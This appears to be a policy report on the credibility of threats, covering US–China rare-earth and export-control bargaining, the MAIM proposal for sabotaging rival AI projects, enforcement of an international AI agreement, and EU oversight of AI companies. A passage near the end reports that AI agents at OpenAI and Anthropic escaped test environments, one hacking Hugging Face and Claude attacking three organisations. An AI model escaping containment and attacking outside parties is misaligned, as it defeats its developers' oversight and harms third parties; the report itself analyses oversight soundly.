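The United States would need years to replace China's refined rare earths, compared with the seven months the Defense Department needed to replace Claude. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in products such as magnets for cars and missiles. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies, and ten days later China announced its broadest rare-earth controls yet. By 10 November both governments had suspended their new measures for a year. In November 2026 they extended the suspensions, but only for two months.

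### What the ownership rule changed

The overseer here is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls. Since 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also keeps an "Entity List" of foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending restricted goods to those on the list needs a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes its general policy on such applications as "a presumption of denial".

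Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries only if the bureau listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm abroad and buy through it. The bureau kept adding such firms to the list, but their owners could create more.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), automatically applied the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Indirect and combined holdings counted, so a company was covered if two listed companies each owned a quarter of it. The Treasury had long used the same test for its financial sanctions.

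The rule applied to firms the bureau had never heard of, so the government's screening list no longer showed everyone the restrictions covered. Exporters had to establish who owned their customers, and the bureau could penalise them for an unlawful sale even if they had made an honest mistake. In the model, the rule lowered *C* because the bureau no longer had to track down each new subsidiary itself.

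The bureau later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce the number of licence applications by only 245. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, since many exporters would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence they expected the bureau to refuse.

### What China could withhold

Rare earths are not especially scarce, but separating and refining them is difficult, and China does most of it. The International Energy Agency put China's share of refining in 2024 at 91 per cent and of permanent-magnet production at 94 per cent. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) gives the same figures. China's share of mining is lower, at roughly 60 to 70 per cent depending on which metals one counts. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) gives about 70 per cent for refining, which looks more like a mining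 figure. A new mine outside China helps little if its ore still has to go to China for refining.

Dysprosium and terbium matter most for the high-performance magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also dominates the supply of several other minerals that American industry needs, including gallium and germanium for semiconductors and graphite for lithium-ion batteries.

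China had already used some of this power. In December 2024 it banned exports to the American military of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also stopped approving most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that many people saw this as retaliation for President Biden's tighter controls on chip technology. The bureau therefore had recent reason to expect a response when it issued its ownership rule.

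### From the April tariffs to the October controls

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on most of America's trading partners. Two days later China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, gave national security and non-proliferation as the reasons. By mid-April the United States was charging tariffs of 145 per cent on most Chinese goods, and China was charging 125 per cent on American ones. The two governments cut these tariffs steeply in May, but China kept the licence requirement. Shortages of rare-earth magnets interrupted some car production that spring.

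China's controls of 9 October went much further. Six notices covered five more rare earths, processing equipment and know-how, industrial diamonds, and materials for lithium batteries. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to companies outside China. A foreign manufacturer would need Chinese permission to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value.

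Notice 61 also copied the American rule. Chinese officials would, in principle, refuse applications for companies on China's own control lists and for subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by those companies. They would also refuse applications for foreign military users. They would decide case by case on applications connected with making advanced chips, or with AI research that had potential military uses, which would have let China slow supplies to the industry that American controls were meant to protect.

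On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November. The parts of Notice 61 that covered goods made abroad were not due to take effect until 1 December. So when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, each had made a large threat that he had not yet carried out.

### The agreement and its extension

The United States dropped the 100 per cent tariff, as TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the other terms. The United States would suspend the ownership rule and some port fees for a year, and cut its fentanyl tariffs by 10 percentage points. China would suspend its October controls, act against exports of fentanyl ingredients, drop retaliatory tariffs,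 and buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025.

| Measure | Suspension began | First end date | Extended to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US ownership rule | 10 November 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's six notices of October 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's restrictions of December 2024 on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | 9 November 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
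| China's licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | Never suspended | | |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military | Never suspended | | |

China suspended the controls it had added in October but kept those it had been using since the spring. The White House overstated the concession when it described China's promise of general licences as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Pillsbury, a law firm, pointed out that China had announced no change to the April licensing system and that its ban on exports to American military users remained in force.

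Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the American ownership rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau intervened. This might have constrained the government slightly, because it would have to act publicly to keep the rule suspended.

The commitment turned out to be weak. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the Busan deal to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). On 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to run out, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed the notice needed to extend it. That notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no policy reason for the extension.

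China announced its own extension on 9 November (UDN, *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月*, 2026). The separate extension for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite followed on 24 November (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

### Whether rare earths caused the retreat

The bureau's documents suggest that it suspended the rule for a reason unrelated to its enforcement work. In September 2025 it argued that national security required the ownership rule "or a stricter rule" and asked for comments on whether to set the threshold below 50 per cent. Six weeks later it suspended the rule without considering the comments or claiming that listed companies had stopped using subsidiaries to evade controls.

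Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the rule's suspension as an exchange for China's suspension of its rare-earth restrictions. The matching dates support this, as does the fact that China announced its October controls ten days after the rule took effect and copied the rule's ownership test.

The White House document does not pair one concession with another, however, and the United States wanted several things from the deal. Soybean farmers wanted their Chinese customers back. Carmakers needed basic chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. China had blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories after the Dutch government took control of the company, and promised in the deal to let trade resume. The Trump administration also tried to avoid an economic confrontation before the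 November 2026 midterms, according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*.

The rule may also have been a bargaining chip from the start, in which case giving it up was not a retreat. But on rare earths, the United States mainly gained the removal of controls that China had not yet imposed when the rule came out. That was little to gain from a bargaining chip, unless the promised general licences brought much more material than before. Rare earths were probably the main reason for suspending this rule, and one of several reasons for the wider truce.

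They did not entirely stop the bureau from enforcing chip controls. On 15 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, it announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres will need a licence to provide companies based in China with significant computing power from such chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

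China had warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November, five days after the chip rule took effect, it extended its export relief for gallium and germanium. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that by then South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. The bureau may have judged that China would tolerate a measure aimed at one industry more readily than one that reached subsidiaries in every industry. China may also be waiting until January to respond, so a few days without retaliation are weak evidence that it will tolerate the rule.

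Responsibility for the two policies has also become less divided. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the administration's dealings with China. His position is therefore something like Ban Ki-moon's in 2016, since he has a say over both the punishment and the assets the other side might withhold. An official with both jobs can time a new control to avoid the worst retaliation, but he can also give up the control in exchange for concessions.

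### China's own exposure

China's counter-threat was credible in the sense that China had already carried out smaller versions in December 2024 and April 2025. The October version would have hurt China much more. It faced a 100 per cent tariff in a large export market, and its magnet makers would have lost sales. The controls applied to every country, so they would also have given Japanese and European manufacturers a reason to look for other suppliers.

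Notice 61 would also have been hard to enforce. Chinese officials cannot inspect a motor factory in Mexico, so they would have had to rely on companies passing declarations along the supply chain that stated what share of an item's value came from Chinese rare earths. They would also have had to rely on companies' fear of losing future supplies. Refusing a licence for a shipment still in China is far easier. China suspended the controls that were costly and hard to enforce and kept the April licences, which suggests that its own exposure limited the scale of its counter-threat but did not remove it.

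Those licences also let China apply pressure during the truce. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in October 2026 that rare earths were arriving, though not at the agreed volume or pace. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, a US official told the Financial Times in September that China had met two thirds of its commitment. UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026) cites other media reports of an unnamed think tank's claim that exports to the United States fell by 75 per cent in the year after Busan. That figure is weak evidence because it is unclear which materials the think tank counted.

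Greer attributed some of the shortfall to parts of the Chinese government that were "quite bureaucratic". He may be right, since case-by-case licensing is slow even when officials want to help. But a government could also use slow licensing to withhold a third of the supply deliberately, and American officials could not easily prove that the delays were intentional. Each late licence is also too small a provocation to justify ending the truce, as with Schelling's salami tactics.

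The bureau filed its extension on 5 November. The next day, Bessent and Greer complained about mineral deliveries in a call to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. The September agreement included the extension, so withholding it would have broken the truce, but the United States had given up its most obvious means of pressing for the minerals before the two officials asked for them.

### Statistical evidence on sanctions threats

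A single case cannot show how much dependence usually weakens a threat. The largest collection of relevant cases is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. Its updated version, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi published in 2014, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. It includes threats that governments never carried out. Older collections mostly counted imposed sanctions, so they missed many cases in which the target gave way early.

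In a 2013 study, Bapat, Kobayashi, Morgan and Tobias Heinrich tested which explanations of why sanctions succeed held up when they varied the other factors in their statistical models. Two held up for both threatened and imposed sanctions. Governments were more likely to get their way when the sanctions would cost the target severely and when an international institution was involved. Many other proposed explanations did not hold up consistently.

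The first result concerns the target's dependence on the country making the threat, and it fits the condition that punishment must hurt enough to be effective. It does not measure how much a threat weakens when the threatening country depends on the target, which was the American problem in 2025. TIES records the expected cost to both sides, but only in broad categories such as minor and severe, so it cannot show what happens when a country's dependence on imported magnets rises from half to nine tenths.

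Selection effects make the estimate harder still, because governments that fear retaliation may never make threats. The data also end in 2005, before China began to use mineral exports in this way. Success is also hard to define. China suspended its October controls after the threat of a 100 per cent tariff, and the United States suspended the ownership rule after China announced those controls. A researcher who counts negotiated settlements as successes could credit both governments with a successful threat.

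### Stockpiles and new supply

The United States can reduce its exposure by storing the minerals or finding other producers. Suppose a country would be 9 units better off punishing a supplier than backing down, counting the direct losses from punishing but not the losses from a cut-off. It loses 1 unit for each month without a mineral and needs 36 months to build a replacement, so *H*, its loss from a cut-off, is 36. Its threat is then credible only if *q*, the chance of a cut-off, is below 0.25. A 12-month reserve lowers *H* to 24 and raises the limit to 0.375. A 28-month reserve lowers *H* to 8, which makes the threat credible even if a cut-off is certain.

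A reserve and a new refinery therefore work best together, because the sooner the refinery is running, the less time the reserve has to last. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and to guarantee it a minimum price. Without that guarantee, China could bankrupt a new competitor by selling cheaply for a few years. The deal also covers a large magnet plant, which the company expected to open in 2028.

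The US government is also paying for supply abroad. In February 2026 the US International Development Finance Corporation offered $565 million to Serra Verde, a Brazilian producer whose deposit contains dysprosium, with an option for the US government to take a minority stake. According to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*, the company wants to raise output to 6,500 tonnes of rare-earth oxides a year by 2027. Trump signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand during his trip to Asia in October 2025.

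In November 2026 Trump said the United States would "catch" China within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this too optimistic and expects China to keep its dominance until at least 2030. The magnet plant's opening date alone makes the sceptical view more plausible. Some of the exposure should shrink sooner, because weapons makers need far less material than carmakers and a modest reserve could last them longer.

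But much of any reserve would have to come from China, which still forbids exports for American military use. If China licenses less for civilian use than American factories consume, those factories will have nothing to spare for a reserve either.

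## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

American export controls try to slow China's AI companies by limiting the chips they can buy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a harsher measure, the threat of disabling a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

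Under MAIM, each state would be an overseer of its rivals' projects and a target of their threats. The MAIM debate is still mostly theoretical. But in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged American-owned data centres in the Gulf, which gives some evidence of how exposed such sites are and how much attacking them achieves.

### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. They conclude that rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait to see which happened, and that a state expecting this would have little reason to start.

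A state would first have to discover that a rival had such a project and distinguish it from ordinary commercial AI. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their successors. The state would then escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or their power plants. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop, and Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

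They believe this situation already exists, because states can spy on each other's AI projects and disrupt them without a treaty. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. They also want an agreement not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

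Mutual vulnerability is meant to calm both sides. If neither can protect its project, neither can expect to complete a bid for dominance, and neither has to act before the other becomes safe from attack. A state that began moving its computers underground would give its rival a reason to strike before the work was finished. The paper estimates that building underground takes three to five times as long as normal construction, so the rival would have plenty of time to strike.

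But unlike a Cold War nuclear power, which threatens to strike back after an attack, a state carrying out a MAIM threat strikes first, at a rival that may still be able to retaliate. Mutual vulnerability therefore discourages the sabotage as well as the bid for dominance, producing a hostage effect in this report's terms.

### What the threatening state has exposed

The threatening state's most obvious exposed asset is its own data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles, so both sides are vulnerable. But a state that is behind in AI has less to lose from an exchange of sabotage, and it is also the state most likely to want one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope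 of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

Both sides also depend on the same few chip suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. A conflict that reached Taiwan could cut off both the saboteur and its target from new chips. It would also make sabotage more damaging, because neither side could easily replace destroyed chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to make more of its own chips partly for this reason.

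Data centres and networks also serve customers outside the dispute. A state that attacked a rival's cloud company might disrupt hospitals and banks in friendly countries, or its own companies. That loss belongs in *C*, since it would occur even without retaliation.

### Data centres damaged in the Gulf

Iran responded to the American and Israeli attacks of 28 February 2026 by striking Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. On 2 March Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A drone that landed near a third site, in Bahrain, had also damaged it. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an AP report, describes structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires.

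AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that one can take over if another fails. The strikes of 1 March disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain made AWS's whole Bahrain region unavailable. AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restore access to Bahrain, or to data stored only in one of the UAE zones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the company promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

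These attacks were retaliation in a war, and AWS was running ordinary cloud services at the sites. Still, the attacks show that relatively cheap weapons can put a modern data centre out of use for months. The effect on users can be limited, however. AP found only localised disruption in March, although Reuters' source said some banking operations were affected. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that most customers of the lost UAE zone had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copied data. A project that needed one enormous site for a single training run would be harder to move.

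American companies had data centres in the Gulf that Iran could strike, but this did not stop the United States from attacking Iran. Washington may have expected Iran to leave the data centres alone, or it may have cared too little about them for the risk to matter. Either explanation suggests that a threat to a few commercial sites abroad does little to deter a government that thinks its security is at stake.

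A much larger site may be different. The UAE is building an AI campus with American partners including OpenAI and Nvidia, and its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster. In April Iran's armed forces warned that the site could become a target and released a video that they said showed its location. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was likely to replace the planned ten-square-mile campus with a network of sites across the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, which summarises the report, lists blast-resistant concrete, drone interceptors and underground buildings among the options. G42, the Emirati company in charge, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

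Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to avoid this kind of fortification. The UAE has good reason to fear Iranian drones, but the concrete that guards against them would also help protect American computing from China. Chinese officials would have to judge the concrete's purpose from outside, which would be harder if the computers were spread over many sites.

### Knowing when to act

In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Refining MAIM*, a critique by its Technical Governance Team. The paper lists seven conditions for deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble meeting them. Its main criticism is that MAIM lacks a clear red line that a rival can monitor. An intelligence recursion might move too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. It could also arrive gradually, as AI does a slightly larger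 share of the research with each new model. A state could then cross the line in steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to respond if a rival crosses the line, but it needs inspections to know when that has happened.

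Outside observers can count chips and data centres more easily than they can judge new methods. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had used much less hardware than its American competitors. Observers could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. A state that expected such a mistake might strike first.

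Hendrycks and Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered these critics in September 2025. They argue that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line lies. They think poor observation is a danger in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

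The last point is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would reduce it, because a state that thinks its rivals cannot see its project has less reason to fear sabotage. The comparison with infrastructure is also weaker than it looks. A vague red line can work for the American power grid because everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut it down, whereas outsiders might see nothing unusual about a data centre in which AI systems had taken over the research.

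### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project rather than stop it, because developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. MIRI also mentions two tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept making progress, but acknowledges this is a small sample.

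Iskander Rehman and his co-authors at RAND, an American research institute, make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. The threat therefore gives a state little reason to halt, especially if it thinks it could finish the project.

To make the punishment worse than compliance, the threatening state would have to aim at other things the rival values. MIRI thinks this would turn MAIM from a threat to stop a project into a threat to punish a country, with a much greater risk of war.

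Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to divert money and time to protecting its project, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would keep going after such a response. The first part of this reply is plausible, but it is weaker than the original paper's claim that a state "must assume" its rivals will disable the project before it is nearly complete. A delay is worth something if governments use it to negotiate.

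### Whether a state would carry out the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the threat would be credible, because the target could deter the sabotage in turn. The 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. They might also doubt that dominance was coming, since Chinese AI was only about six months behind when Wildeford and Delaney wrote.

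An example with invented numbers combines this objection with the one about delay. Suppose a state values stopping a rival's project for good at 40 (*V*). It would lose 3 by backing down (*R*), 2 by carrying out the sabotage (*C*), and 20 if the rival retaliated by disabling the state's data centres (*H*). The state would act even if retaliation were certain, because *V* + *R* is 43 and *C* + *H* is only 22. If sabotage brought only a delay worth 10, the state would act only if the probability of retaliation (*q*) was below 0.55.

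Now add a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would cost the state 1,000. This raises the right-hand side by 20.

| What sabotage achieves | No risk of nuclear war | 2 per cent risk of nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops the project for good | Credible at any *q* | Credible at any *q*, but only just |
| Delays the project | Credible if *q* is below 0.55 | Not credible, even if *q* is zero |

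Hendrycks and Khoja think such criticisms wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A state would sabotage a project because it saw an imminent threat, so it would not need to survive a first strike or identify an attacker. The target might not know who sabotaged it, which would lower *q*. But it might guess, because only a few countries could carry out such an operation.

Their own example illustrates the bigger problem, which is that the target can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They cite American warnings of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as proof that vague threats can deter. If those warnings deter China from attacking the American power grid, they may also deter it from attacking the power supply of an American AI project.

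Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The American attacks of 2025 and 2026 show that states sometimes carry out threats of this kind, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The IAEA also lost access to the bombed sites because of the attacks, whereas MAIM relies on inspections to become more stable over time.

The mildest forms of the threat are the most believable. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare to disrupt them. However, MIRI expects covert sabotage to cause only delays, which is a problem for MAIM. Physical attacks could do more lasting damage, but they would give a nuclear-armed rival much more reason to escalate.

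### What an AI agreement would have to control

MIRI would prefer earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centres. An international agreement could set such limits and appoint a body to enforce them. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing such agreements. Their principle is that any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under control.

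| What the body must control | Main methods | What a member state could withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in declared data centres | Resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements, shutdown | Access to the sites and the inspectors' safety |
| Newly made chips | Tracking from factory to data centre, halting production | Access to factories, or the chips themselves |
| Hidden chips | Satellites, aircraft, electricity records, informants | Airspace and electricity records |

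The first two parts and the methods for the third come from the taxonomy. The right-hand column partly extends the taxonomy to the question of what would leave the enforcing body exposed.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider declared data centres manageable, because inspectors could have continuous access and the operator could cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. New chips also look manageable while so few companies can make them. Having so few chipmakers would help inspectors, but it would also give the countries where those companies operate unusual power over the agreement, because an overseer could not easily suspend chip deliveries to a country that makes the chips.

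Hidden chips are the hardest part of monitoring. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though that figure comes from a single analysis. A site with 100 such chips could fit in a 12-metre container. Satellites don't need the country's permission, but surveillance aircraft need access to its airspace, and power monitoring requires its utilities' cooperation. The body would therefore depend most on a state's cooperation when looking for smaller sites that the state might be hiding.

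The taxonomy covers the enforcing body's work only up to detecting a violation, not who would run the body or how it should respond. A body could be excellent at detecting violations and still be unable to threaten the country that housed its staff.

### A hypothetical agency in a member state

In a hypothetical case, twenty countries agree to limit the training of powerful AI models and create an agency to enforce the limit. The agency accepts Country A's offer of a headquarters and also puts its main computers there. These computers check reports from every member's data centres and issue the licences that AI chips need to keep running. A few years later, inspectors find a prohibited training run in Country A, and the agency threatens to suspend the country's chip deliveries.

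Suppose the suspension is worth 12 to the agency (*V*), and the agency would lose 4 by backing down (*R*) and 3 by enforcing the suspension (*C*). The inspectors at Country A's data centres are worth 5 to the agency, its headquarters staff 10 and its computers 20. If Country A seized all of them in reply, the agency would lose 35 (*H*).

| Where the agency keeps its staff and computers | *H* | The threat against Country A is credible if |
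| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in Country A | 35 | *q* is below 0.37 |
| Headquarters in Country A, working copies of the computers elsewhere | 17 | *q* is below 0.76 |
| Only the data-centre inspectors in Country A | 5 | *q* takes any value |

(In the second row, the working copies reduce the loss from seized computers from 20 to 2.)

The same threat against Country B, which hosts only a similar group of inspectors, would be credible whatever Country B did to those inspectors. Country A could therefore break the agreement at less risk than the other members. Because the other members would know this, they might refuse limits that the agency could not enforce against its host.

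If Country A can operate the computers after seizing them, it could also refuse licences to its rivals and shut down their AI services. Those rivals might then press the agency to lift the suspension they had supported. The counter-threat would harm countries that had broken no rule, much as a threat to UN funding in 2016 put children outside Yemen at risk.

Moving everything to another member would only give that country the same advantage. A better host might be a country with few AI chips and no AI project of its own, since the agency would rarely need to threaten it. But countries other than the host can also apply pressure, as the United States has done by imposing sanctions over the International Criminal Court in The Hague.

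The agency could instead divide its computers among five countries and require any three sites to approve a licence or a shutdown. No single host could then block a decision, as the UN could block air strikes in Bosnia, or shut down a rival's chips on its own. This would not protect the inspectors, who have to work in each country's data centres. The agency could try to have Country A's chips switched off before withdrawing its inspectors, but someone would still have to stay to check that the chips remained off.

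## Regulators and evaluators that rely on the AI companies they oversee

No agency like that one exists yet. The bodies that oversee the leading AI companies today have narrower powers, and most need the companies' help to do their work. The European Commission has had legal powers over general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, since August 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models with the companies' permission. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

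| Overseer | What it can threaten | What it needs from the companies | What it could lose by acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Fines, or restricting or recalling a model | Documents, incident reports, models to test | European users' access to models; trade with the United States |
| UK AI Security Institute | A damaging report, or advice to ministers to legislate | Models before their release | Early access; investment in Britain |
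| Embedded evaluators | A critical report, or a public objection to redactions | Internal systems, data and conversations with staff | Access and, for some, income |

### The European Commission's new powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

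Before these powers applied, the Commission had to wait for companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing to any access. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself if the company's documents are inconclusive, and it is building secure facilities for these evaluations.

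The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

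That summer, AI agents had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both had done so. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had no overall picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press. It had therefore asked both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

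The Commission's dependence on the companies for information weakens the threat of a fine, because a company can lower its chance of punishment by reporting less. The penalty for misleading answers helps only if the Commission can discover that they were misleading. Its own tests may reveal what a model can do, but they won't show what happened on a company's servers in July.

By early December the Commission had not punished either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts some research, which may cover the internal tests during which the agents escaped. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out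 that Article 55 still requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. If the exemption is wide, the Commission will have least power over unreleased models, which may be a company's most capable.

### What Europe could lose by enforcing the Act

A fine leaves the model running, so it does little harm to European users. A recall would take the model away from every European business that relies on it, and the Pentagon's seven-month effort to replace Claude suggests how disruptive that could be. Europe also has few substitutes of its own. The Decoder says it has no frontier AI companies. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an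 AP report, says the EU now sees its reliance on Amazon, Google and Microsoft as a systemic vulnerability.

A company that expected a fine could threaten to keep its next model out of Europe. If it did so, it would lose customers in a large market, probably to a competitor, so the counter-threat is not very believable from one company. It would be easier to believe if the US government told all the companies to withhold their models.

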